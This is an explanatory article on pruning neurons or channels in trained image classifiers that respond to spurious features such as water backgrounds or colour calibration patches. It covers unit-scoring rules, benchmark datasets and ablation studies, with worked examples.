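# Pruning neurons linked to spurious features in trained classifiers

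## What pruning a unit for a spurious feature means

Pruning for a spurious feature is a way to repair a trained neural network that classifies images. Some of the network's internal units respond to a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no causal tie to it, such as the water behind a seabird or a colour chart beside a harmless mole. Pruning means finding those units and switching them off. Most versions leave the rest of the network unchanged and do no further training.

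A feature like this is called a spurious feature or a shortcut, and relying on one is called a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. A core feature, such as the bird or the lesion, is relevant to the label. Shortcuts occur in ordinary data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, mention butterfly photographs, most of which also show flowers, and chest X-rays in which networks relied on a hospital's metal tokens instead of signs of pneumonia.

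### Units and class scores

The network processes an image in layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. In a fully connected layer, each neuron produces one number. In a convolutional layer, a small filter slides across the input and produces a grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map. "Unit" means either a neuron or a channel, as in the experiments in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018). A unit's output on an image is its activation. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so a unit outputs exactly zero when an image contains nothing it responds to.

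The last layer of units, the penultimate layer of the network, feeds a linear layer with one weight for each pair of unit and class. The score of a class is

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

where the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights from each unit to that class, and b is a constant called the bias. The class with the highest score wins. Setting a₂ to zero deletes the term w₂a₂ and leaves the rest of the sum alone.

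An invented classifier has two units, one for webbed feet (weight 1.5) and one for water (weight 1.0), and a bias of −1.0. It labels an image "waterbird" if the score is positive. A gull at sea activates the feet unit at 0.6 and the water unit at 3.0, so its score is 1.5 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.9. Setting the water unit to zero lowers the score to 1.5 × 0.6 + 0 − 1.0 = −0.1, and the classifier labels the gull a landbird. The table adds the other combinations of bird and background. Landbirds activate the feet unit at 0.2, and the water unit's activation is zero on land. If about a quarter of the training images show water, the water unit's average activation is about 0.8.

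| Image | Intact | Water unit at zero | Water unit at its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2.9 (right) | −0.1 (wrong) | 0.7 (right) |
| Waterbird on land | −0.1 (wrong) | −0.1 (wrong) | 0.7 (right) |
| Landbird on water | 2.3 (wrong) | −0.7 (right) | 0.1 (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | −0.7 (right) | −0.7 (right) | 0.1 (wrong) |

After either cut, the background no longer affects the score, as intended. But every image in one class is now misclassified, because training fitted the bias with the water unit contributing and the cut didn't adjust it. Holding the unit at 0.4 would happen to classify all four images correctly. Zeroing the unit also doesn't change the score of the waterbird on land, because the unit was already at zero there. Helping that bird would require cutting a unit that responds to land and counts against "waterbird".

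### Forms of the cut

Pruning a unit most commonly means holding its activation at zero. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this to units in a scene classifier, without retraining, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. Holding the activation at its average over a set of images removes as much information about the particular image, but it leaves a constant term in every class score, which can move the boundary between classes.

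The value used to replace a pruned unit's output affects how much damage the pruning does. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Pruning deletes what the unit carried about the image. It may also feed later layers a value that looks like information about a different image, or that conflicts with their other inputs, which Li and Janson call spoofing. To estimate the first kind alone, they searched for the constant that does the least harm. For the median component in GPT-2-small, a language model, this constant did 11.1% of the harm of zeroing and 33.0% of the harm of using the average. Most of the component's apparent importance under zeroing was therefore due to spoofing. Morcos and colleagues had found the reverse order in image networks, where fixing a unit at its average hurt accuracy more than fixing it at zero. A likely reason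 is that their networks turned negative activations into zero, so units often output zero anyway. The image result is the closer guide for pruning classifiers against shortcuts, though it doesn't mean that zero is neutral in every layer. The least harmful constant also isn't necessarily the right one for a repair, because Li and Janson choose it to stay close to the original model's predictions, and a repair is supposed to change some of them.

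Another form of pruning sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero instead of its activation. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) did this to the weights from penultimate-layer units to the classes in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*. Zeroing all of a unit's outgoing weights has the same effect as zeroing its activation, since the product is zero either way. Zeroing only some of them can remove the unit's influence on one class while keeping its influence on another.

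The mildest form of pruning scales a unit's activation down by a factor between 0 and 1. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) call this soft pruning in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*. It weakens the unit without removing its effect entirely, which is useful when nobody is sure what the unit does.

Pruning a unit for a spurious feature differs from the older and much more common practice of pruning for compression, which aims for a smaller network that behaves like the original. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) formalizes that aim as keeping at most a given fraction of the neurons while the loss, the measure of error, rises by no more than a small tolerance. Networks can often be pruned heavily with little loss of accuracy. In *Efficient Network Inference via Hardware-Aware Architecture Search, Model Pruning & Quantization*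 (2026), accuracy fell only from 99.24% to 98.28% at a pruning rate of 70%. Someone who prunes to remove a shortcut wants the predictions to change on exactly those images where the shortcut misleads. Steady accuracy after heavy pruning therefore doesn't show whether the shortcut is gone.

### Groups and measures of accuracy

Detecting a shortcut requires splitting the test images into groups, each containing all examples with the same label and the same state of the spurious feature. Two bird classes and two backgrounds, for example, make four groups. Minority groups are those without the usual pairing, such as waterbirds on land, and they are rare or absent in training. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. A classifier that relies on the background does well on the common groups and badly on the rare ones, so its worst-group accuracy is low.

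Average accuracy can hide the problem, and papers compute it in different ways. A ResNet-18 (a common convolutional network) that Le and colleagues trained on birds correctly classified 99% of landbirds on land, 78% of landbirds on water, 46% of waterbirds on land and 91% of waterbirds on water. Weighting these figures by group size in the test set, as Le and colleagues do, gives an average of about 84%. Weighting them by group size in the training set, as Kirichenko and colleagues do, gives about 96% for the same classifier, because the minority groups are very small there. Averages are therefore a poor basis for comparing papers, and worst-group accuracy is safer.

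A successful repair may well lower average accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained bird classifier had an average accuracy of 98.1%, weighted by each group's share of the training data, and a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. After they retrained its last layer on balanced data, the average fell to 94.2% and worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%. The average fell because the shortcut had been helping on most images.

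Class accuracy is accuracy on a single class, with its groups pooled. For the ResNet-18 above, it is about 69% on waterbirds and 89% on landbirds. When there are many classes, accuracy on one can collapse with little effect on overall accuracy. When Bau and colleagues removed 20 of 512 units from one layer of their 365-class scene classifier, its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, while accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The ski resort figures come from a balanced two-way test, where guessing gives 50%, so they are not the share of ski resorts recognised.

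### Waterbirds, ISIC and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds to study classifiers' reliance on backgrounds. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) and land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the four training groups as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The test set splits each class evenly between the backgrounds, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

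The same study turned CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, into a shortcut task in which the label is blond or dark hair and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Dark-haired men and women are about equally common (66,874 and 71,629), so gender is not very informative about them, and the problem is almost entirely confined to blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, and accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%. The test set has only 180 blond men, so one changed prediction moves their accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

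Both sets are somewhat artificial, and both remain in wide use, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes. The skin-cancer images of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) contain an unintended shortcut. Some show an elliptical colour patch, used for calibration, next to the lesion. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images, or 46%, and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. Because the minority group, malignant lesions with a patch, is missing, researchers have to create it by pasting patches into test images. Le and colleagues did this for all 821 malignant images in their test set. Their ResNet-18 recognised 57% of these lesions without a patch and 37% with one.

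Nauta and colleagues measured a far larger effect in a different network. Pasting a patch beside malignant lesions reduced the share that the network classified as malignant from 0.886 to 0.191. They then retrained the network on images with the patches erased, so it could not have learned the shortcut, but pasting in patches still reduced the share from 0.839 to 0.512. Part of the drop in any such test probably occurs because the pasted object is unfamiliar. Pruning that removed the shortcut perfectly might therefore still leave a gap between malignant lesions with patches and those without. Results are also difficult to compare across papers, because they use different subsets of ISIC and some, such as *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), report a ranking measure on it instead of group accuracy.

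### Why cut instead of retraining

The usual remedies need data that a classifier's user may not have. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group DRO, trains a network to do well on its worst group and requires a group label on every training example. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues, needs a smaller dataset in which all groups are equally common. Linhardt and colleagues describe a user who has neither. A third party trained the model on unreleased data in which images of horses often carried a copyright tag, and the user has only a modest number of images, all without the tag. The user can't balance the groups because one is missing, but can still change the units directly.

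The other common reason to prune is to save computation. Group DRO may take several full training runs to tune, but DFR takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even with more than a million images. Where balanced data exist, pruning therefore saves little over DFR and still has to match its strong accuracy. Pruning also needs data, because most rules for finding the units that respond to the shortcut require at least a few images that show it.

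Pruning also presupposes that the network has learned something besides the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on Waterbirds and then replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, and for a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds it rose from 38.4% to 94%, so both networks had already learned the core features. But a grey background removes the shortcut from the image before any unit responds to it, whereas pruning has to remove it from the network, where the same units may also respond to the bird.

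Whether pruning can do this depends on three things, which the experiments measure with varying care. The first is how many units must be pruned before the classifier stops relying on the shortcut, which could be a handful or half the layer. The second is whether accuracy on some class collapses in the process, as it did in the two-unit example. The third is how much else pruning removes, since many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, and switching one off removes all of them together.

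## How the units to cut are chosen

A layer has hundreds or thousands of units, and the ones that respond to a spurious feature aren't labelled. Choosing which units to cut therefore requires a rule for scoring them and a cut-off. Some scores measure how strongly a unit responds to the feature, while others measure how much the unit changes the class score. A unit can rank high on one and low on the other, so the choice of rule often determines which units are cut.

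### Comparing activations

The simplest score is the activation contrast. For unit i it is

dᵢ = (mean of aᵢ over images with the feature) − (mean of aᵢ over images without it)

where aᵢ is the unit's activation. Computing it takes a label on each image for the presence of the feature, but no outline of the feature and no knowledge of the later layers. A channel's output is a grid, so the user first reduces it to one number. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried both the grid's average and its maximum and let validation accuracy decide.

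The images with the feature and the images without it should come from the same class, as Delzer and Bender point out, because the feature is correlated with the label. In the skin images that Nauta and colleagues counted, only benign lesions have a colour patch, and malignant lesions make up about a fifth of the images without one. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on every benign lesion and 0 on every malignant one, with or without a patch. Over all images, its mean is 1 with a patch and 0.80 without, so its contrast is 0.20 and it looks mildly spurious. Over benign images alone, its contrast is zero, which is correct because the unit does not respond to the patch.

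Some rules use the correlation between activation and feature instead, which is a rescaled contrast:

rᵢ = dᵢ √(p(1 − p)) / σᵢ

Here p is the share of images with the feature and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the unit's activation. The rescaling matters because the size of an activation is partly arbitrary. In a network that turns negative activations into zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles the contrast but leaves the correlation and every prediction unchanged. But a unit that responds weakly and reliably to the feature can have a high correlation and still have little effect on the predictions. Neither score separates the feature from whatever tends to appear with it. If most patched photographs came from one clinic, units that respond to that clinic's lighting would also score high.

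Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, replace the feature labels with the network's own mistakes. For each class they compute

δᵢ = (median of aᵢ over misclassified images) − (median of aᵢ over correctly classified images)

and suppress units with δᵢ above zero. Most misclassified waterbirds stand on land, so a unit that responds to land gets a positive score in the waterbird class. In a simplified linear model, the reason is easy to see. The spurious part of an image adds some amount g to the unit's activation when the usual pairing holds and subtracts g when the pairing is broken. If the mistakes are exactly the images with a broken pairing, the core part cancels and δᵢ is about −2g. Units with a negative g, which are more active when the pairing breaks, are the ones to suppress.

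Real mistakes have other causes too, such as blurred or mislabelled images, and Zheng and colleagues don't try to tell spurious units from core ones in any other way. They also retrain the last layer after suppressing the units. The rule needs only class labels, but it also needs misclassified images, which usually have to come from held-out data. Seven of the nine biased classifiers that Delzer and Bender trained, for example, made no errors on their training data. Held-out images may not help either. Singla and Feizi (2021) note in *Salient ImageNet* that a network can use a shortcut to classify every available image correctly, and a score based on failures then misses the shortcut. The skin images are an example, because they include no malignant lesion with a patch that could be misclassified.

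### Matching units to regions and words

Other rules ask where in the image a unit responds. Network dissection, which Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, treats each channel as if its job were to outline some concept. It enlarges the channel's grid to the size of the image and keeps only the positions with the highest activations. It then compares this region M with the region L that the concept occupies, using intersection over union:

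IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The vertical bars stand for the total number of pixels across all images. An IoU of 1 means the regions coincide, and 0 means they don't overlap. Zhou and colleagues kept the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, compared them with 1,197 concepts in an annotated image collection, and counted the unit as a detector if its IoU exceeded 0.04. Bau and colleagues later kept the top 1%, used a segmentation network to outline 1,825 concepts, and listed matches with an IoU of at least 0.04.

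A unit can be a good detector even if its IoU is low. One unit in the scene classifier of Bau and colleagues matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, yet a simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% balanced accuracy. IoU can be low partly because the region M always covers 1% of the total image area. If a concept covers 30% of that area, the IoU can't exceed 0.01/0.30, or 3.3%, even if the unit responds to nothing else. A perfect detector of water backgrounds could therefore fall below the 4% cut-off. Anyone looking for a background shortcut has to keep a larger share of the activations or accept a lower IoU.

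Network dissection also depends on its list of concepts. A unit that responds to a concept missing from the list scores badly, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, and a dermatologist's colour patch is unlikely to be on a list of everyday objects, parts and materials. The user can add it, but has to supply outlines of it. Each unit also gets only its best-matching label, so a unit that responds to both water and feathers may be labelled a water unit, with no warning that cutting it would also remove its response to feathers.

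Free-text captions avoid the fixed vocabulary. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents MILAN, a system that writes a short description of each unit. It takes the 15 images that activate the unit most and marks the regions where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile. A captioning model, trained on people's descriptions of about 20,000 units, proposes 50 candidates. MILAN picks the description d with the highest value of

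log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

where E is the set of marked regions, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe them with d, and p(d) is the probability of d for any unit at all. Subtracting the last term favours specific descriptions over phrases that would fit almost anything. To find units for a shortcut, the user searches the descriptions for telling words. In an experiment with class names written on images, the words were "text", "word" and "letter".

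This rule needs no labelled images from the user, but the user has to know what the shortcut is and guess how it will be worded in the captions. The captions can also be wrong. MILAN's caption for a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes, so a search for "cupcake" would have missed the unit. Another caption described the athletes in a picture when the marked region was the crowd. Similarly, a unit that responds to a patch beside a lesion could get a caption about skin. Human descriptions aren't a firm standard either, because three people describing the same unit agreed only weakly, with average similarity scores between 0.17 and 0.27, where identical texts would score 1.

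For a known artifact with a clear outline, Le and colleagues devised the neuron spurious score. They first compute a heatmap with GradCAM, a method that uses gradients to estimate which parts of an image drive a given output, here the activation of one unit. They set every pixel above a threshold to one and the rest to zero. The score is the share of this highlighted region that lies on the artifact, averaged over N images:

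sᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ [ Σ(bᵢⱼ ⊙ mⱼ) / Σ bᵢⱼ ]

In this formula, bᵢⱼ is the thresholded heatmap of unit i on image j, mⱼ is the artifact's mask, ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel, and the inner sums run over pixels. A score of 1 means the unit's highlighted region always lies inside the artifact.

The spurious score divides the overlap by the area of the unit's own region, so a unit that responds to only part of the artifact can still score high. If a heatmap highlights 100 pixels, 80 of them on a patch of 400, the spurious score is 0.80, but the IoU is 80/420, or 0.19. The score is less informative for large features, because a heatmap scattered at random over an image that is 70% background would score about 0.7 for the background. Le and colleagues call units above 0.7 spurious on skin images, where patches are small. The same cut-off would be much weaker evidence on Waterbirds, where the spurious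 feature is the background.

The score requires masks, but Le and colleagues used only 50 training images. These images have to show the artifact, because an image without it adds zero to the average for every unit. Averaging hides differences between units. On the skin images, the highlighted region for units with middling scores was on the patch in some images and on the lesion in others. A unit whose region covered parts of both in every image would also be polysemantic and could get the same score.

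Region-based scores work poorly for features that have no specific location in an image. Singla and Feizi note that heatmaps may not reveal cues such as gender and race, so these scores are unsuitable for gender, the main shortcut in CelebA. Activation contrast still works for gender if someone has labelled the images.

### Response and contribution

None of the scores so far accounts for a unit's outgoing weights. Two invented units in the penultimate layer of a skin-lesion classifier show why this matters. Their activations are averages over benign lesions, and their weights are those leading to the class "benign".

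| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation with a patch | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Activation without a patch | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Contrast | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Weight to "benign" | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Contrast × weight | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Contribution to the score without a patch | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Ranking by contrast puts A first, by 1.8 to 0.4. But the patch raises the "benign" score by only 0.18 through A and by 0.60 through B, so ranking by contribution puts B first. The rankings differ because a unit can respond strongly to a feature but have little effect on the decision. Cutting A, a clear patch detector, would leave more than three quarters of the patch's effect in place. Cutting B would remove most of the effect, along with 0.90 of the score for benign lesions that have no patch. B evidently also responds to something else, which may be a core feature. Ranking by contribution is therefore more likely to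 weaken the shortcut, but also more likely to harm recognition of the class.

Singla and Feizi first selected the units that contributed most to each class. They averaged each penultimate-layer unit's activation over the images assigned to the class, multiplied the average by the unit's weight to that class, and kept the five units with the highest products. Because this finds important units whether or not they are spurious, five crowd workers then judged each unit from its five most activating images, heatmaps, and versions of the images altered to activate it more. A unit counted as spurious for a class if most workers said it focused on a separate object or the background. Of the 1,160 pairs of unit and class across 232 classes, 160 counted as spurious, including one where the unit focused on fingers for "band aid".

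The procedure needs no artifact labels and can find shortcuts that nobody suspected, but it covers only five of 2,048 units per class. Singla and Feizi examined a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because units in such networks are easier to interpret. An ordinary classifier has different units, so the resulting list doesn't transfer to it, although the images and heatmaps can help to test it.

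Units in earlier layers have no single weight connecting them to a class, but the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes with the unit's activation, can be used instead. Multiplying the gradient by the contrast estimates how much of the feature's effect passes through the unit. In the penultimate layer, the gradient equals the weight and the estimate is exact. In earlier layers, the estimate holds only for small changes in activation, and setting a unit to zero is often a large change.

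Layer-wise relevance propagation deals with depth differently. It starts from the class score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, give a common version of the step from unit k to unit j in the layer before:

Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ · aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺)

Rₖ is the relevance of unit k, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k, and wⱼₖ⁺ is that weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The constant γ gives extra influence to positive contributions. A unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all units in the next layer, and the relevances in each layer add up to the class score. With γ at zero and no bias, the relevance of a penultimate-layer unit is aⱼwⱼ, its term in the class score. Relevance measures only how much a unit contributes to the score, so identifying spurious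 contributions still requires comparing images with and without the shortcut.

Gradients can also be combined with the network's errors to find spurious features. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a network's activations into candidate concepts and checks which of them the gradient would strengthen or weaken to correct each error. The gradient tends to strengthen a spurious concept when the network missed a class and weaken it when the network wrongly predicted one. The method needs only class labels. Suppressing its top-ranked concepts improved worst-group accuracy by as much as 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 points on CelebA. On CelebA, however, the concepts coincided only partly with gender. The concepts are also directions that may involve many units, so the ranking does not identify individual units to cut.

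The most direct test of a unit's contribution is to remove it. Bau and colleagues ranked units by how much accuracy on one class fell when they removed each unit alone. They ranked the units on training images, then measured the effect of removing sets of them on held-out images, so that chance patterns in the ranking wouldn't inflate the result. For a shortcut, the test would measure how removing a unit changes the accuracy gap between images with and without the feature. Removing one unit at a time can miss duplicates, though. Several units in the scene classifier matched "airplane", and when two units have the same function, removing either one may change little. Neuron Shapley addresses this by averaging a unit's effect over many sets of removed units, which takes much more computation.

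### From an unnamed artifact to a list of units

Most of these rules require someone to have already noticed the shortcut. Spectral Relevance Analysis is a way to find shortcuts that nobody has noticed. It uses heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation to group the images of a class by how the network arrived at its prediction. If most heatmaps for "horse" highlight the animal but some highlight a corner of the picture, the images highlighted in the corner should form a cluster, and someone inspecting those images may find a copyright tag there.

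The method first measures the similarity of each pair of heatmaps h and h′, for example as exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. It keeps only the similarities between near neighbours, which become the links in a network of images. It then computes the network's graph Laplacian, a matrix whose eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues vary little between linked images. Each image's entries in these eigenvectors become its new coordinates, which places tightly linked images close together. An ordinary clustering algorithm or a person can then separate the groups.

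Anders and colleagues scaled this up to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They ranked the classes by a separability score, which is high when clusters are compact and far apart. In "garbage truck", one cluster consisted of images with the same watermark. When they inspected 103 classes by hand, a high score was a good sign of an artifact, but classes with low scores could contain one too. The most distinct clusters don't always reveal a shortcut, so a person still has to judge what the images in each cluster have in common. In "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters showed good examples of the class, and only the third, of bare male torsos, pointed to a shortcut.

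The result is a set of images, and pruning needs a set of units. The missing step is to treat cluster membership as the artifact label, split the class into images inside and outside the cluster, and compute each unit's contrast between them. Weights or gradients can then turn the contrasts into contributions. Anders and colleagues use the labels differently. They estimate a direction v of length 1 in activation space that separates images with the artifact from those without, and replace every activation vector a by

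a′ = a − v(v·a) + v(v·z)

where z is the average over images without the artifact. This fixes the component along v and leaves the rest alone. If v lay exactly along the axis of one unit, the operation would hold that unit at its average over clean images, which is one form of pruning. In general v involves many units. Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, also work with a whole direction: they subtract the difference in mean activations between majority and minority groups, and need group labels to compute it.

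A short list of units can replace such a direction when the contrasts are concentrated in a few units. For example, if ten units account for 90% of the sum of squared contrasts, cutting them removes most of the direction. Any ten units account for only about 2% of the sum when the contrasts are spread evenly over 512 units.

Delzer and Bender's comparison of correction methods covers the first half of this route, from clusters to contrasts. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis to label artifacts for several methods. One way they find an artifact's direction is to divide the covariance between activation and artifact label by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, this equals the activation contrast. They use the contrasts as a direction to project out, and never rank or cut single units.

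The results on the labels are discouraging. Delzer and Bender made the task hard by using 1,000 images per dataset, with only ten in each minority group. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. With synthetic squares on a bright or dark background, between 82% and 100% of the images in each resulting group belonged there. With portraits whose watermark varied in opacity, only 20% of the 30 images assigned to one minority group belonged there. For blond hair and gender, the heatmap analysis gave no usable labels, and the plots often grouped the portraits by background colour. The choice of layer for the heatmaps mattered most. A middle layer worked best for the squares, and one of the last two worked best for most other images.

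Wrong labels weaken the contrast. If a share p₁ of the images labelled as having the artifact have it, and a share p₀ of the others don't, random errors multiply every contrast by p₁ + p₀ − 1. For the watermark group, p₁ = 0.20 and p₀ = 0.991, so 19% of the true contrast remains. The ranking of the units would stay the same in principle, but an average over 30 images is noisy, and a fixed cut-off could miss every relevant unit. Errors from clustering are also rarely random. If the cluster reflects background colour instead of the artifact, the units with the highest contrast will be those that respond to background colour.

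### How many units to cut

The simplest method is to cut every unit whose score exceeds a threshold, which needs no labels beyond those used to compute the score. Le and colleagues cut units with a spurious score above 0.7, and Zheng and colleagues suppress those with δᵢ above zero. Neither threshold depends on how much the classifier relies on the shortcut. Even if the classifier's mistakes had nothing to do with any shortcut, up to half of the units would have a δᵢ above zero by chance. A strict threshold may select no units even when many units each carry a little of the feature.

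Removing a fixed number or share of units, such as the 20 of 512 that Bau and colleagues removed, needs no further labels. It also makes rules for choosing units easy to compare, because each rule removes the same number. But the right number for one network may be far too high or too low for another, and the user can't tell without testing the result.

The user can choose how many units to cut by measuring accuracy on validation images, which requires only class labels. The user cuts units in order of their scores and stops when accuracy falls and does not recover. However, ordinary validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images, so removing it tends to lower accuracy. In the experiment with class names written on images, this rule led to cutting 8 units, whereas using test images with misleading names would have led to cutting 13. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep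 Visual Features* also used validation accuracy to order the text units, starting with those whose removal lowered accuracy least. Half of the validation images carried the correct name, so the units that the classifier relied on most to read it would tend to come last.

Worst-group accuracy on validation images is a better guide, but it requires labels for both the class and the feature, and enough images from every minority group. Delzer and Bender had two validation images per minority group in most of their datasets, so one changed prediction moved a group's accuracy by 50 percentage points, and they consider model selection on such data unreliable. If the feature is a detachable artifact like the colour patch, the user can create the missing images by pasting it in, though this introduces the unfamiliarity effect that Nauta and colleagues observed. If the feature is a background or a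 person's gender, the user has to find real images, and with enough of them could retrain the last layer instead of pruning.

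## Ablation experiments on ordinary classifiers: how few units a class depends on

The expectation that cutting a few units can change what a classifier does comes largely from ablation experiments unrelated to shortcuts. In these experiments, researchers cut units of an ordinary classifier to learn what those units contribute. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups found that accuracy on a single class could depend on a handful of units. They disagreed about whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than the rest, and part of that disagreement remains.

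### Cutting the most important units for a class

Bau and colleagues made several cuts in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, including the 20-unit cut for "ski resort" described earlier. The table compares these cuts. The most important units are those that lowered accuracy on "ski resort" most when removed one at a time. The middle column again comes from the two-way test, where guessing gives 50%.

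| Units cut | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two-way figures make the loss look smaller than it is. Half of the test images show other scenes, and a 365-class network probably labels few of those as ski resorts, so it gets nearly all of them right. On that assumption, the intact network recognised about 63% of the ski resorts, and the network without the top 20 units about 7%.

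The results for the other classes were similar. When Bau and colleagues removed the top 20 units for each class in turn, accuracy on that class averaged 53.0%. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points. About 4% of the layer's units were therefore almost enough to recognise a class, and the network could barely recognise it without them.

This result covers only one late layer, since the 12 convolutional layers below it stayed intact. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, counted nodes (the counterparts of units) across a whole vision transformer, which has 74,160 of them. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the network's decisions about the class while every other node was held at its average value. The sets averaged 15.0% of the nodes, or about 11,000, and 2.66% of all nodes were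 in at least 90% of the sets. The percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Bau and colleagues, because the architecture and the standard of success differ, but a class that needs 20 units in one layer can still need thousands across the network.

A class can also depend heavily on a single unit. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units one at a time from AlexNet, an older and smaller convolutional network, trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15, while overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on some class by over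 10 points when removed, but no single unit lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

Chance accounts for some of this, because the worst loss among 365 classes would be above zero even if a cut did no systematic harm. If a cut changed whether the network was right on 5% of the images in every class, equally often in each direction, the worst-hit class would lose about 5 points with this experiment's 200 test images per class. Losses of 23 and 50 points are far larger. Zhou and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with only 50 test images in each. The same calculation gives about 10 points there, so a moderate loss in one class is weak evidence of systematic harm.

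Zhou and colleagues then removed units greedily, at each step choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Averaged over all classes, that accuracy fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units had a negligible effect. They seem to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same images, which would exaggerate the drop somewhat. Bau and colleagues tested on held-out images and still found that accuracy on the class collapsed almost completely after 20 removals.

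When Zhou and colleagues removed random directions in activation space instead of units, the worst-hit classes lost less accuracy, so class information was partly aligned with the units. Training with dropout, which randomly switches off channels in a layer, spread the information across more units. The worst losses from removing a single unit became much smaller in that layer, although they grew in the layer below. The number of units a class depends on therefore varies with how the network was trained, and the same probably holds for shortcuts.

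Similar dependence appears outside convolutional image networks. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing the nodes identified for a concept from vision transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for removing the same number of random nodes. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), cutting 22 neurons shared by an audio model's classes for anger and happiness lowered accuracy on both. In a music task, cutting class-specific neurons improved accuracy on "country" and "pop", perhaps because the model had been overusing those neurons.

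### Why the average hides the loss

Overall accuracy is an average of class accuracies, weighted by class size. If class c has n_c of the N test images and its accuracy changes by Δ_c, overall accuracy changes by

ΔA = Σ (n_c / N) Δ_c

With 365 equally large classes, each class's accuracy has a weight of 1/365 in the average. The 23-point drop for "youth hostel" lowers the average by 0.06 points, and the 15-point drop for "bedroom" lowers it by another 0.04. Even a class that fell from 100% to zero would lower it by only 0.27 points.

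The same arithmetic shows that the ski resort experiment also damaged other classes. Cutting the top 20 units lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points, and "ski resort" could account for at most 0.27 of that. The other 364 classes must therefore have lost a net total of more than 100 percentage points of class accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which occur in many scenes. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best match a concept tend to be important for many classes. Removing a unit that clearly detects some feature is therefore likely to affect classes that the user wasn't trying to change.

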